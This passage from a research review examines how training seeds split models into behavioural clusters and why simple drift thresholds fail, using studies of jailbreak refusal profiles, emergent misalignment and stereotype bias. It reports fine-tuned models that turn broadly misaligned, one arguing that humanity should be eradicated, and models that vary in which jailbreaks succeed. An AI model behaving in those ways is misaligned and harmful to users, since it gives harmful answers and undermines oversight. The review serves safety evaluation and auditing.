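Results from pretraining are mixed but mostly point to stability. *PolyPythias* concludes that language modelling is largely stable across ten seeds at each of five model sizes, with some exceptions. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion weights each averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 percent over a set of tasks. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-weight model, even when every run saw the data in the same order. Averaging over many tasks can hide such variation.

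The way researchers measure agreement can also hide clusters. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and model configuration. The test checked whether a model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best and worst seed was 0.061, or about three percentage points of accuracy for models well above chance. But the scale deliberately compresses scores at or below chance. A model that guesses at random and a model that always prefers the wrong sentence would differ by 0.07, although the second may be following a consistent heuristic.

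Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' predictions directly. They used five of the *PolyPythias* seeds at each size, from 14 million to 410 million weights. For every pair of runs, they measured how differently the two models predicted the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_A\,\Vert\,p_B)=\sum_s p_A(s)\log\frac{p_A(s)}{p_B(s)}$$

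Here $p_A(s)$ and $p_B(s)$ are the probabilities that models A and B give to token $s$. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical.

Runs became more alike in the first 256 steps, while they were learning how common each word is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but runs of the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Runs agreed well on common words, but on rare words they ended up further apart than they had been before training.

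This is the best evidence that larger models vary less, but the largest model in the study is very small by current standards. The measure is also an average over pairs, so it can't reveal clusters. Suppose five runs split into groups of three and two, with a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between them. Six of the ten pairs contain one run from each group, so the average distance is 0.6. Five runs all 0.6 apart would give the same average.

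### Conditions that favour clusters

Clusters are most likely when more than one rule fits the training data and those rules give different answers on the test. The question-formation and parentheses experiments meet both conditions, and MNLI comes close.

Clustered outcomes are also likely when a training recipe is barely sufficient for learning a skill. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained image generators on small black-and-white grids divided into groups of squares. Every group had to contain an even number of squares of one colour. Models reliably learned this rule for groups of up to four squares, but learning was unreliable for groups of six, and they never learned it for groups of nine or more.

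Wang and colleagues explain this as a race between learning the rule and memorizing the examples. Each extra square made the rule take about ten times as long to learn, from roughly 1,000 steps for groups of two to 100,000 for groups of four, but had little effect on when memorization began. With groups of six, learning and memorization happened at about the same time. More training examples delayed memorization, and models that failed to learn this rule from 2,048 examples could learn it from about 4,000.

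Unstable training can also split runs, as it did with noisy pretraining data, but it doesn't always. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a 3-billion-weight Llama model learned from answers generated by older copies of itself. At four learning rates, all three seeds collapsed in the same batch, and at four lower rates, all three stayed stable for 500 steps. A learning rate closer to the boundary between stability and collapse might have split the seeds.

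### Clusters of behaviour and basins

Almost all this evidence concerns clusters of behaviour, and most of the studies that found them didn't measure loss barriers. Zhao and colleagues looked only at scores and losses, and Sumit and colleagues explicitly left the loss surface to future work.

Li and colleagues also grouped models by their outputs. Among 79 question-formation models, they found separate groups following the linear and hierarchical rules. They also found groups among the 270 parentheses models, but these don't all reflect chance, because the models came from 18 different recipes with 15 runs each.

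Clusters of behaviour don't necessarily correspond to basins. Two question-formation models could follow the same rule but have a barrier between them because their neurons are ordered differently. Two models could also be close together in one basin but score very differently, if a small change in the weights affects whether their answers are in a valid format.

The Qwen2.5-0.5B runs would be a good place to check this, because they share all their starting weights except those in the reset layers. The 80 runs at 10 percent MMLU data form 3,160 pairs, fewer than Juneja and colleagues measured for BERT. Until someone checks, an evaluator who finds two groups of scores in a reference population can't assume that a loss barrier will show which group a new model belongs to.

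## Do safety and value-related behaviours fall into clusters across runs?

There is little direct evidence on this question. In the largest relevant study, which compared 150 models, each pretraining run led to its own pattern of refusals, and the patterns don't appear to fall into a few groups. The studies of emergent misalignment and social bias described below repeat each training recipe too few times to show whether their results cluster.

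### Comparing refusals prompt by prompt

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether models trained by the same recipe refuse the same requests. They started with 75 existing language models of one billion weights, pretrained by 25 recipes that differ only in their pretraining data, with three seeds per recipe. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and changed only the order of the examples between copies. This produced 150 models.

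The test used 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, and a separate model judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model that refuses a prompt 15 times out of 20 has a non-refusal rate of 25 percent on that prompt. A model's non-refusal rates on all the prompts make up its profile.

To compare two profiles, the researchers used the Pearson correlation. It is 1 if the two models' rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, and 0 if the rates are unrelated. Because luck affects a rate based on only 20 answers, even a model compared with itself would score below 1. The researchers corrected for this by dividing by the reliability of the two profiles:

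$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}}$$

Here $r_{AB}$ is the measured correlation between models A and B. The reliability $\rho$ is the estimated correlation between a model's profile and a second profile of the same model made from 20 new answers per prompt. It is calculated by comparing one half of the model's answers with the other half. In one recipe, models that shared a pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945, so the corrected correlation is 0.984.

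| What the two models share | Mean corrected correlation | Range across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.966 to 0.994 |
| The same recipe and seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 | 0.830 to 0.861 |
| The same recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 | 0.716 to 0.857 |
| Neither pretraining data nor pretraining run | 0.779 | 0.456 to 0.863 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new pretraining data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Smaller models, with 150 and 300 million weights, showed a similar drop between pretraining runs.

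The judge model made many mistakes, mostly by failing to recognise refusals. In one sample, it counted 55 percent of answers as non-refusals, while human annotators counted 30 percent. The annotators also labelled answers from four of the models. On those answers, the gap between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only a recipe was 0.156 using the human labels and 0.203 using the judge's. The human figure is uncertain, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294, but it supports the main finding.

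### Repeating a run from the same seed

The seed alone doesn't determine a model's profile. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, initial weights and order of examples. In a short test of such repeats, the weights differed after the first step, probably because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors. By the end of pretraining, the weights of the same-seed runs were about 94 percent as far apart as those of runs with different seeds.

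After safety training, models from these same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for different-seed runs of that recipe. Sharing just the initial weights or just the order of the examples made no detectable difference.

An auditor therefore can't remove chance from a comparison by having the developer pretrain the successor with its predecessor's seed. Safety training is much easier to reproduce. When the researchers repeated it on the same pretrained models with the same seeds, the corrected correlation was 0.9999.

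### A few groups, or a different profile for every run?

Chang and colleagues compared different kinds of model pairs rather than looking for clusters, but their results limit what clusters could exist. If the 75 pretraining runs fell into a few tight groups, two runs in the same group would have almost the same profile. Across all 2,775 pairs of runs, no two models from different runs had a correlation above 0.863, so each run seems to have its own profile.

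Runs also differ mostly by degree. For two models of the same recipe from different pretraining runs, only about 7 of the 3,211 prompts in this comparison had a non-refusal rate of at least 90 percent in one model and at most 10 percent in the other. By contrast, some of the question-formation models described earlier followed a rule every time, while others never did.

An experiment on the models' internal activity supports the same conclusion. Chang and colleagues found a direction in each model's activity that separates harmful from harmless instructions and is linked to refusal. They then adjusted one model so that, for each prompt, its value along this direction matched the value in a model from another run. This closed about half the gap between the two models' profiles, measured against the correlation between models that share a pretraining run. When they assigned the values to the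 wrong prompts, the profiles moved further apart. Much of the difference between runs may therefore lie in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal, which can vary smoothly.

Looser groups are still possible. The larger BERT cluster on MNLI contained models with very different scores, so members of a cluster needn't be nearly identical. Three pretraining runs per recipe are too few to show groups within a recipe. The researchers plotted the correlations between all 150 models but arranged them by recipe, so groups that cut across recipes wouldn't show up as blocks. They released the judge's label for every prompt, so anyone could apply spectral clustering to the profiles.

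The evidence against clusters is much stronger for safety training. If 12 percent of safety-training runs landed in a minority cluster, as fine-tuning runs did for BERT on MNLI, two models from the same pretraining run would land in different clusters 21 percent of the time, which would split about 16 of the 75 pairs. But the lowest correlation in any of these pairs was 0.966. Of 240,825 comparisons, each between a pair's responses to one prompt, only one found that one model almost always refused and the other almost never did. Even if only 2 percent of runs landed in the minority cluster, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one split pair.

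Chang and colleagues note that in earlier work on BERT, by contrast, changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement than changing the pretraining seed. This may be because BERT's output layer was randomly initialised for fine-tuning, whereas this safety training added no new weights.

### One internal measure that does split

A related internal measure divided the pretraining runs into two clear groups. Chang and colleagues took the average difference between a model's activity on harmful and harmless instructions, this time at the last token of the instruction, and measured how far each test prompt's activity lay along that direction. In 71 of the 75 runs, the identity of the instruction's last token explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation between prompts. In the other four, it explained 3 to 5 percent.

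This split probably has little to do with values. About 84 percent of the harmful instructions used to find the direction ended in a word, compared with 19 percent of the harmless ones, so in most runs the measure may just reflect how a sentence ends. It is not known what the measure reflects in the other four runs. The profiles show no matching split. On the internal measure, each of the four runs had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.18 with the other runs of its recipe, but the profiles of any two models of the same recipe had a correlation of at least 0.716.

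A group of 4 in 75 runs would also be easy to miss, because a reference population of twenty runs would contain no member of the group about a third of the time.

### Identifying a run from its refusals

A model's profile is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched each of the other 75 models to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98 percent were correct on average. In a similar test, they tried to identify the pretraining data behind unseen runs and were right for only 24 of 50 models.

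Matching is harder when the safety training changes. The researchers retrained some models with different safety data and tried to match them to the original 75 references. With all the prompts, they matched 12 out of 12 correctly, though some only by tiny margins. With 50 prompts, only 14 percent of matches were correct.

The new safety data changed the profiles more than a new pretraining run did. The profiles of models that shared a pretraining run but had different safety data had a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.811 for separate runs of one recipe. Almost all of the drop came from one collection of prompts, and the safety data the researchers removed included training examples from that collection. On the other prompts, the correlation was 0.821.

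A change in safety data can therefore stand out clearly from chance, at least on prompts related to the change. A change in pretraining data would be much harder to detect this way because 0.779 is so close to 0.811.

### The average refusal rate behaves differently

Correlation does not measure differences in overall refusal rate. If a successor answered every prompt 10 percentage points more often than its predecessor, their profiles would still have a correlation of 1. An evaluator therefore also has to compare the models' average refusal rates.

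Pretraining data matters much more for the average non-refusal rate than for the profile. The table shows how much of the variance in that average comes from each source, according to two judge models. The WildGuard figures include a correction for that judge's errors.

| Source of variance | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 23% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 49% |
| Safety-training seed | 19% | 28% |

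The ranking depends on the judge, and the estimates are rough, with an interval of 12 to 70 percent for the 49 percent figure. With both judges, chance accounts for a large share, since the two lower rows add up to 51 percent with one judge and 77 percent with the other.

Using WildGuard's uncorrected labels, a single model's average rate typically differs from its recipe's true average by 3.4 percentage points. The difference between two models of the same recipe would then have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. In this setting, a five-point change in refusals between a model and its successor would be unremarkable, even if the developer had changed nothing. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model of each, the result contradicted the comparison of the six-model averages 23 percent of the time.

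### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes argued that humanity should be eradicated. Later studies produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice.

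Models trained on bad financial advice could plausibly fall into clusters across runs. A model could learn to give bad advice only about money, or to behave badly in general. Both would fit the training data but lead to different answers on other subjects.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for such alternative solutions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Between runs they varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of the weight updates at each stage of training. Some schedules lowered the size steadily, while others repeatedly raised and lowered it. Large updates late in training might push a model from one low point of the loss surface into another.

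The researchers then looked for pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large difference in alignment within a pair would suggest a separate solution in which the model learns the financial advice without becoming broadly misaligned. The largest difference they found was small, and it shrank when they tested the models on more questions, as sampling noise would. In most of their experiments with different models and datasets, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

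This is weak evidence against clusters, because the runs differed in their schedules as well as their seeds. Zhang and colleagues also say that the runs may have reached different minima of the loss that all produce misalignment. Measuring the loss barrier between two runs would help settle this, since all the runs started from the same model. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which broad misalignment was an easier and more stable solution than narrow misalignment, which could explain why every schedule led to broad misalignment.

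A model's earlier training seems to partly determine which questions it answers badly. In the same study, internal activity recorded before the narrow fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions in alignment scores after it. This fits the refusal results, where the pretraining run mattered more than the seed of the later training.

Small differences in the training data can also make a change in a model look lasting. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Just 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again.

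If two developers had each run one of these two versions of the experiment, one would have ended up with an aligned model and the other with a misaligned one. An evaluator could easily have mistaken the models for two clusters from a single recipe, when the recipes differed in the length of the answers. Rao and colleagues also checked for an abrupt turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw one in the first phase of training but not in the later phases, so such a turn isn't a reliable sign that behaviour has changed.

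As with the addition task, a strict cutoff can exaggerate differences between models. Rao and colleagues followed earlier work in counting an answer as misaligned only if a judge model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100. A model whose answers mostly score 28 would therefore look completely misaligned, while one whose answers mostly score 32 would look fine.

Domingues and colleagues replaced the single misalignment rate with separate rates for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ a lot in which behaviours had changed. This resembles the refusal results, where two models could refuse equally often but on different prompts.

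However, they fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so their main results can't show how much of these differences is due to chance. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same seed. They argue that the shared seed rules out training randomness as the cause of the difference between the two models. This claim is too strong, because the models learn from different answers and so receive different updates. An order of examples that happens to increase misalignment in one model needn't have the same effect on the other. Repeating each fine-tuning with several seeds would show how large such effects are.

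### Stereotypes in a Korean model

Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, reports results for each seed separately. Han fine-tuned a 27-billion-weight model to write shorter, plainer Korean and checked whether this also changed its use of stereotypes. The test had 8,139 questions about people from different social groups. None gave enough information for an answer, so the right response was always that the answer was unknown.

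Across three seeds, the share of questions that the model answered with a stereotype rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. Only the largest increase had an interval that excluded zero. The gap between the largest and smallest increases was bigger than the smallest increase itself. Measurement noise can't explain that gap, because testing one model twice under the same conditions changed its score by only 0.013 points.

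The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the model became more prejudiced. The share of stereotyped answers is $S = A \times L$, where $A$ is how often the model gives an answer at all and $L$ is how often that answer is the stereotyped one. The change from the original model (0) to the fine-tuned model (1) then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta S = L_0\,\Delta A + A_1\,\Delta L$$

For the first seed, 1.15 of the 1.24 points came from answering more often and only 0.09 from a change in the kind of answer. Han warns against concluding that the model's underlying preferences stayed the same, because the fine-tuned model didn't answer the same set of questions. But an evaluator who saw only the total could mistake more frequent answering for a change in values.

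Han also trained models on other versions of the same answers, with three seeds for each version. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of questions answered, compared with the original model.

| Answers used for training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original long answers | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | 0.21 |
| Original answers cut short | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | 0.86 |
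| Short answers in the new style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | 0.88 |
| Short answers that keep hedges and questions | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | 4.23 |

Results for the last version varied widely between seeds. One seed made the model answer more often, and two made it answer less often. Three seeds are too few to tell whether these outcomes form separate groups or one wide spread. The range across seeds was about 20 times that of the first version, even though the model, prompts and training settings were the same. A noise floor measured for one recipe may therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the two differ only in how the training answers are written.

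## Why does a single threshold on the average difference fail when runs form clusters?

The usual drift test scores several reference models trained with the old recipe and flags a successor whose score is far from their average. This test can fail when training runs form clusters. If the reference models come from several clusters, the range of scores treated as normal can be so wide that almost any successor passes. If they all come from one cluster, the range can be so narrow that an ordinary run from another cluster looks like drift.

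### The usual test

An auditor trains several reference models with the old recipe, changing only the seed, and scores each of them on some behaviour. If the scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the auditor flags a successor with score $y$ when

$$|y-m|>2s$$

The band is the range from $m-2s$ to $m+2s$. If scores follow a bell curve and there are many reference runs, about 5 percent of models from an unchanged recipe fall outside it.

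*Signal and Noise* (2025) measures seed noise as the standard deviation of the final scores across several runs of one configuration. Developers use the same idea to decide whether an improvement is real. For *Nanopath* (2026), which concerns models for pathology images, researchers trained two recipes with three seeds each. The pooled standard deviation was 0.0017, and they used it to help choose a fixed threshold of 0.004. But the recipes' individual standard deviations were 0.0023 and 0.0004, so the threshold is less than 2 standard deviations for one recipe and about 9 for the other.

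Some drift tests don't account for differences between training runs. *The Moving Target* (2026) compares successive releases of open chat models on trust benchmarks. The average change between neighbouring releases was 3.6 times what the limited number of test questions would produce by chance. This shows that the releases behave differently, but not how much of the change came from new recipes, because retraining an old recipe could also change the scores by more than question noise would.

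*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) estimates noise by asking the same model the same questions twice. The smallest drift the method reliably detects, meaning it would catch it 80 percent of the time, is 2.8 standard errors, or 3.2 percentage points in one comparison. This is a careful way to test whether two particular models behave differently, but it can't show how much two runs of the same training recipe would differ.

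Kaplan checked this separately by repeating three fine-tuning runs with one new seed each. The behavioural results agreed in all three pairs. However, if each recipe sent 12 percent of its runs to a second cluster, there would still be a 49 percent chance that both runs in every pair came from the same cluster. Kaplan also measured traits from the models' internal activity. A new seed changed some of these readings by about 20 percent of the full effect of harmful training, while a new sample of test prompts changed them by only 1 to 3 percent, so error bars based on the prompts alone would have been much too small.

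### Did the recipe change, or only the model?

A drift test can check whether the recipe changed or whether this particular model differs from its predecessor. When all runs of a recipe behave alike, the two checks usually give the same answer. But if runs form clusters, a successor trained with the same recipe can land in a minority cluster and behave quite differently from its predecessor.

Both matter, but for different decisions. Whether to release the successor depends on how it behaves, whatever the cause. People who maintain the training process need to know the cause, because a new seed might fix an unlucky run but wouldn't reliably fix a faulty recipe.

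The refusal experiments show how much two models trained with the same recipe can differ even when runs don't form clusters. Chang and colleagues tried 91 jailbreak templates and found the most effective one for each model. The best template was the same in 67 percent of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27 percent of pairs from different pretraining seeds. Repeating pretraining with the same recipe will therefore usually change which template works best.

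Researchers can easily mistake one run's behaviour for a property of the training recipe. In an early draft, Sahu and Pandey reported that their website-operating model had made the correct click 0 times out of 14, and concluded that training couldn't teach it to. They then trained it with five seeds and got success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. They withdrew the claim because the recipe often worked and the original run had been unlucky.

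### Four kinds of change

When runs form clusters, a successor's score can change for four reasons.

| What happened | Did the recipe change? | Does this successor differ from its predecessor? |
|---|---|---|
| **Another draw:** the successor landed in a different existing cluster | No | Yes |
| **Shift within a cluster:** all the runs in a cluster now behave somewhat differently | Yes | Yes, if it belongs to that cluster |
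| **Change in shares:** the clusters are the same, but more runs land in one of them | Yes | Only if it landed in a different cluster |
| **New cluster:** some runs now behave in a way that no old cluster did | Yes | Yes, if it landed in the new cluster |

These can also happen together. A new recipe might move one cluster and make another more common.

A change in the share of runs that fall in each cluster is the hardest to see from a single successor. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, to recognise hallucinated answers, meaning answers with invented content. With one recipe, 21 percent of runs scored below the required level, compared with 2 percent for a recipe that trained for longer and used smaller weight updates. A developer who trained one model with each recipe would get two working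 models 77 percent of the time and see no sign of the improvement.

### How clusters make the band too wide

Suppose that a share $p$ of runs belongs to cluster B and the rest to cluster A, and that the average scores of the clusters are a distance $d$ apart. The overall mean lies between them, at a distance of $pd$ from the average of A and $(1-p)d$ from the average of B. The gap between the clusters therefore adds a variance of

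$$(1-p)(pd)^2+p\big((1-p)d\big)^2=p(1-p)d^2$$

Runs also vary within each cluster. If the standard deviations within the clusters are $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the total variance is

$$\sigma^2=(1-p)\,\sigma_A^2+p\,\sigma_B^2+p(1-p)\,d^2$$

The usual test treats all this variance as ordinary noise. The illustrations below apply the test to published scores from studies that weren't testing for drift.

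Sahu and Pandey's ten runs seemed to form two clusters, with success rates around 0.09 (40 percent of runs) and 0.80 (60 percent). The mean would be 0.516, and the gap between the clusters alone would give a standard deviation of 0.35. A band of two standard deviations on either side of the mean would run from −0.18 to 1.21. Success rates must be between 0 and 1, so an auditor using this band could never flag a successor, even one that always failed.

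This problem doesn't depend on the exact shares. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers put the chance of a failed run at about 30 percent, which would give a band from −0.06 to 1.24, and that still covers every possible score. The problem also doesn't require real clusters, which ten runs can't establish. The five success rates listed above have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so their band covers every possible score too.

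Comparing the successor directly with its predecessor doesn't solve the problem. Two runs of one recipe land in different clusters with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 48 percent in this example. If the variation within clusters is small, those pairs differ by about 0.71 and the rest hardly differ. The average difference is 0.34, but almost no pair differs by that amount. A threshold just above 0.34 would flag nearly half of all successors trained with an unchanged recipe, while one just above 0.71 would miss a model whose success rate fell from 0.80 to 0.10.

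One might expect clusters that are further apart to be easier to tell apart with this test, but the distance cancels out. The average of cluster B is $(1-p)d$ from the overall mean, and the standard deviation is at least $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In standard deviations, cluster B is therefore never further from the mean than

$$\frac{(1-p)\,d}{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This is greater than 2 only when $p$ is below 20 percent. So a cluster with 20 percent or more of the runs will have an average score inside the band, however badly its models behave.

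One of Choi and colleagues' recipes is very close to this limit. They trained a RoBERTa-large model 59 times to recognise hallucinated answers. Most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59, or 20.3 percent, scored below the required 0.70, and several of these were close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The mean was 0.884, which almost no run scored. By the formula, the average score of the failed runs is at most 1.98 standard deviations below the mean, so a typical failed successor would pass.

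Models from smaller clusters can also pass the test if scores within the larger cluster vary a lot. On the HANS lexical-overlap items, the two MNLI clusters that Juneja and colleagues found have a combined mean of 0.276 and a standard deviation of 0.123, which gives a band from 0.03 to 0.52. A typical model from the smaller cluster scores 0.096, only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. If it replaced a typical model from the larger cluster, accuracy on these items would fall by two-thirds, but the test would not flag the change.

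The worst of the 100 runs scored about 5 percent, which is still inside the band, so the test would not have flagged any run for a low score. The best run scored 55 percent, which is above the band. The test would therefore flag only runs that rely on the heuristic unusually little.

A band this wide also hides real changes in the recipe. The success rates from the website task show how:

- After a shift within the upper cluster from 0.80 to 0.60, a successor would be closer to the overall mean of 0.516 than its predecessor was. The test would rate it as more normal.
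- A new cluster at 0.52 would have the most normal score possible, although the old recipe's runs were mostly close to 0.09 or 0.80.

Suppose a new recipe sent 40 percent of BERT runs to the smaller MNLI cluster instead of 12 percent. The mean would fall by only 0.057, less than half a standard deviation. An auditor could detect that fall by training many successors, but couldn't tell from the mean alone whether every model had become slightly worse or more models had landed in the worse cluster.

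Factories have the same problem. *Functional Mixture Regression Control Chart* (2024) notes that traditional monitoring methods assume one normal state, while industrial processes often have several that nobody observes directly. In *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the normal state depends on which product a plant is making, so a sensor reading that is normal for one product can indicate a fault in another. Auditors have a harder version of this problem because they have to work out which cluster a model belongs to, while a plant operator knows which product is on the line.

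### How missing a cluster makes the band too narrow

The opposite failure happens when no reference run comes from one of the clusters. If a cluster contains a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Share of runs in the cluster | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|---|
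| 40% | 8% | Less than 0.01% | 6 |
| 12% (MNLI) | 53% | 8% | 24 |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 59 |
| 1 in 48 (CoLA) | 90% | 66% | 143 |

The last column gives the number of runs needed to include just one model from the cluster. One model isn't enough to show how much the cluster varies, or even that the cluster exists.

On CoLA, a band based on the out-of-distribution scores of the 47 connected models would run from 0.507 to 0.567. The remaining model scored 0.576. If a developer had released one of the 47 and then happened to train this one as its successor, the test would have flagged it even though the recipe had not changed.

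The result is similar on QQP, although the difference between the clusters matters much less there. A band based on the larger cluster would run from 0.426 to 0.446, just above the smaller cluster's average of 0.424. The test would therefore flag a typical model from the smaller cluster for a difference of about one point in F1.

This kind of false alarm is less likely on MNLI, because scores within the larger cluster vary so much that a band based on that cluster alone would run from 0.081 to 0.521. That band includes the smaller cluster's average of 0.096, so a typical model from the smaller cluster would pass even if the reference runs included none like it.

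When the clusters are tight and far apart, one reference run can reverse the result. In any set of $n$ scores, none can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean. For five scores the limit is 1.79, so the band always includes all five. A successor that scores the same as the minority cluster will therefore pass if one of the five reference runs comes from that cluster and fail if none does. If 12 percent of runs fall in the minority cluster, the five reference runs have a 47 percent chance of including at least one of them, so the successor has a 47 percent chance of passing.

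*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports benchmark scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 for a model fine-tuned to reason in Greek with three seeds. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, so a band of two standard deviations either side of the mean runs from about 65 to 83. Without the second run, the band would run only from 76.0 to 76.6, and a successor scoring 68.7 would be more than 50 standard deviations below the mean. Three runs are hardly more reliable than two. The researchers calculated that the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and even that range assumes the scores follow a bell curve. They suspected an occasional failure affecting about one run in three, which three runs can't confirm.

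To measure how much the number of runs matters, Choi and colleagues ran each of 36 training recipes 59 times. They approved a recipe if its mean score minus two standard deviations was at least 0.70. This rule approved 16 recipes based on the first five runs, but only 11 based on all 59. It was more lenient with fewer runs because small samples often contained no collapsed runs, which made the standard deviation too small.

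Using only a few reference runs causes false alarms even without clusters. If scores follow a perfect bell curve and the auditor has only five of them, a new model from the same recipe falls outside the two-standard-deviation band about 14 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Clusters add to this risk. If 12 percent of runs fall in a cluster, there is a 6 percent chance that all five reference runs miss it and the new model lands in it.

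### When one threshold is enough

A single threshold works well when a behaviour varies little between runs and the change is large. In the Greek experiment, the same three seeds that differed so much in accuracy produced typical reasoning lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words, down from 1,010 before fine-tuning. Seed noise could not plausibly hide a change that large. Whether a threshold is suitable therefore depends on the behaviour as well as the recipe, and an auditor may be able to use one for reasoning length but not for accuracy.

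A single threshold on the average difference can also work for broad performance measures, such as those in *PolyPythias*, where clusters rarely appear, and for refusal patterns when only the safety training is repeated.

A single threshold can still work if the clusters are close together. Two equally large, bell-shaped clusters with the same spread merge into a single peak when their averages are no more than two standard deviations apart. The band then describes the recipe's scores reasonably well, as long as the auditor doesn't need to know which cluster a model belongs to.

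A successor that scores far outside every cluster will also stand out, as long as the clusters don't already cover most of the scale. On the lexical-overlap items, the band from 0.03 to 0.52 would correctly flag a model that scored 0.80. But it would be useless for detecting a fall, because a model that got every item wrong would score only 0.03 below the band. An auditor worried about a particular kind of deterioration can check in advance whether the worst possible score would fall outside the band.

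## How can drift be tested when the reference runs form clusters?

An auditor can compare a successor with each cluster of reference runs instead of with the average of them all. No published drift test appears to do this, so the procedure described here is assembled from standard statistical methods, and its reliability on language models is unknown. It uses only behavioural scores and has four steps:

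1. Check whether the reference runs form more than one cluster.
2. Estimate the probability that the successor belongs to each cluster.
3. Check whether the successor is normal for its likely cluster, or fits none of them.
4. If the new recipe has produced several models, compare the share of runs in each cluster under the old and new recipes.

### The closest published test

*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest existing method. It compares one new model with a set of reference runs, but averages those runs first.

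The method is designed mainly for classifiers that choose between two classes. For each test example, the researchers subtract the model's score for one class from its score for the other. They then draw a curve showing the share of examples with a difference at or below each value. They average the curves of all the reference runs to get a reference curve, then measure the largest vertical distance between it and the new model's curve.

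With thousands of examples, even a trivial distance between the two curves is statistically significant. The researchers therefore measure how unusual the new model is by the smallest share of its results they would have to leave out for the curves to match.

Banerjee and colleagues also used this measure to find how many runs are needed to represent a recipe well. They trained 1,600 small image classifiers, built the reference curve from 800 of them, and averaged the outputs of groups drawn from the rest. After leaving out at most 5 percent of the results, 77 percent of the groups of three models matched the reference curve, as did all the groups of 30. They conclude that the usual handful of seeds is too few.

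Clusters cause the same problem here as they do for an average score. If one of two clusters contains 12 percent of the runs, those runs are about seven times as far from the reference curve as the others, so the test could flag an ordinary run from that cluster as drift. If the clusters are equally large, a model that matched the reference curve exactly would be unlike any the recipe had produced.

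The curves also leave out which example produced which result. Two models could have identical curves and still disagree on many individual examples.

### Do the reference runs form clusters?

Hartigan's dip test, which Zhao and colleagues used on their language models, measures how far a set of scores is from having a single peak. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the $n$ reference runs that score $x$ or less. If the runs form two separate clusters, $F_n$ rises through the lower cluster, stays flat across the gap and rises again. The dip is the distance between $F_n$ and the closest single-peaked distribution $G$:

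$$D=\min_{G}\,\max_x\,|F_n(x)-G(x)|$$

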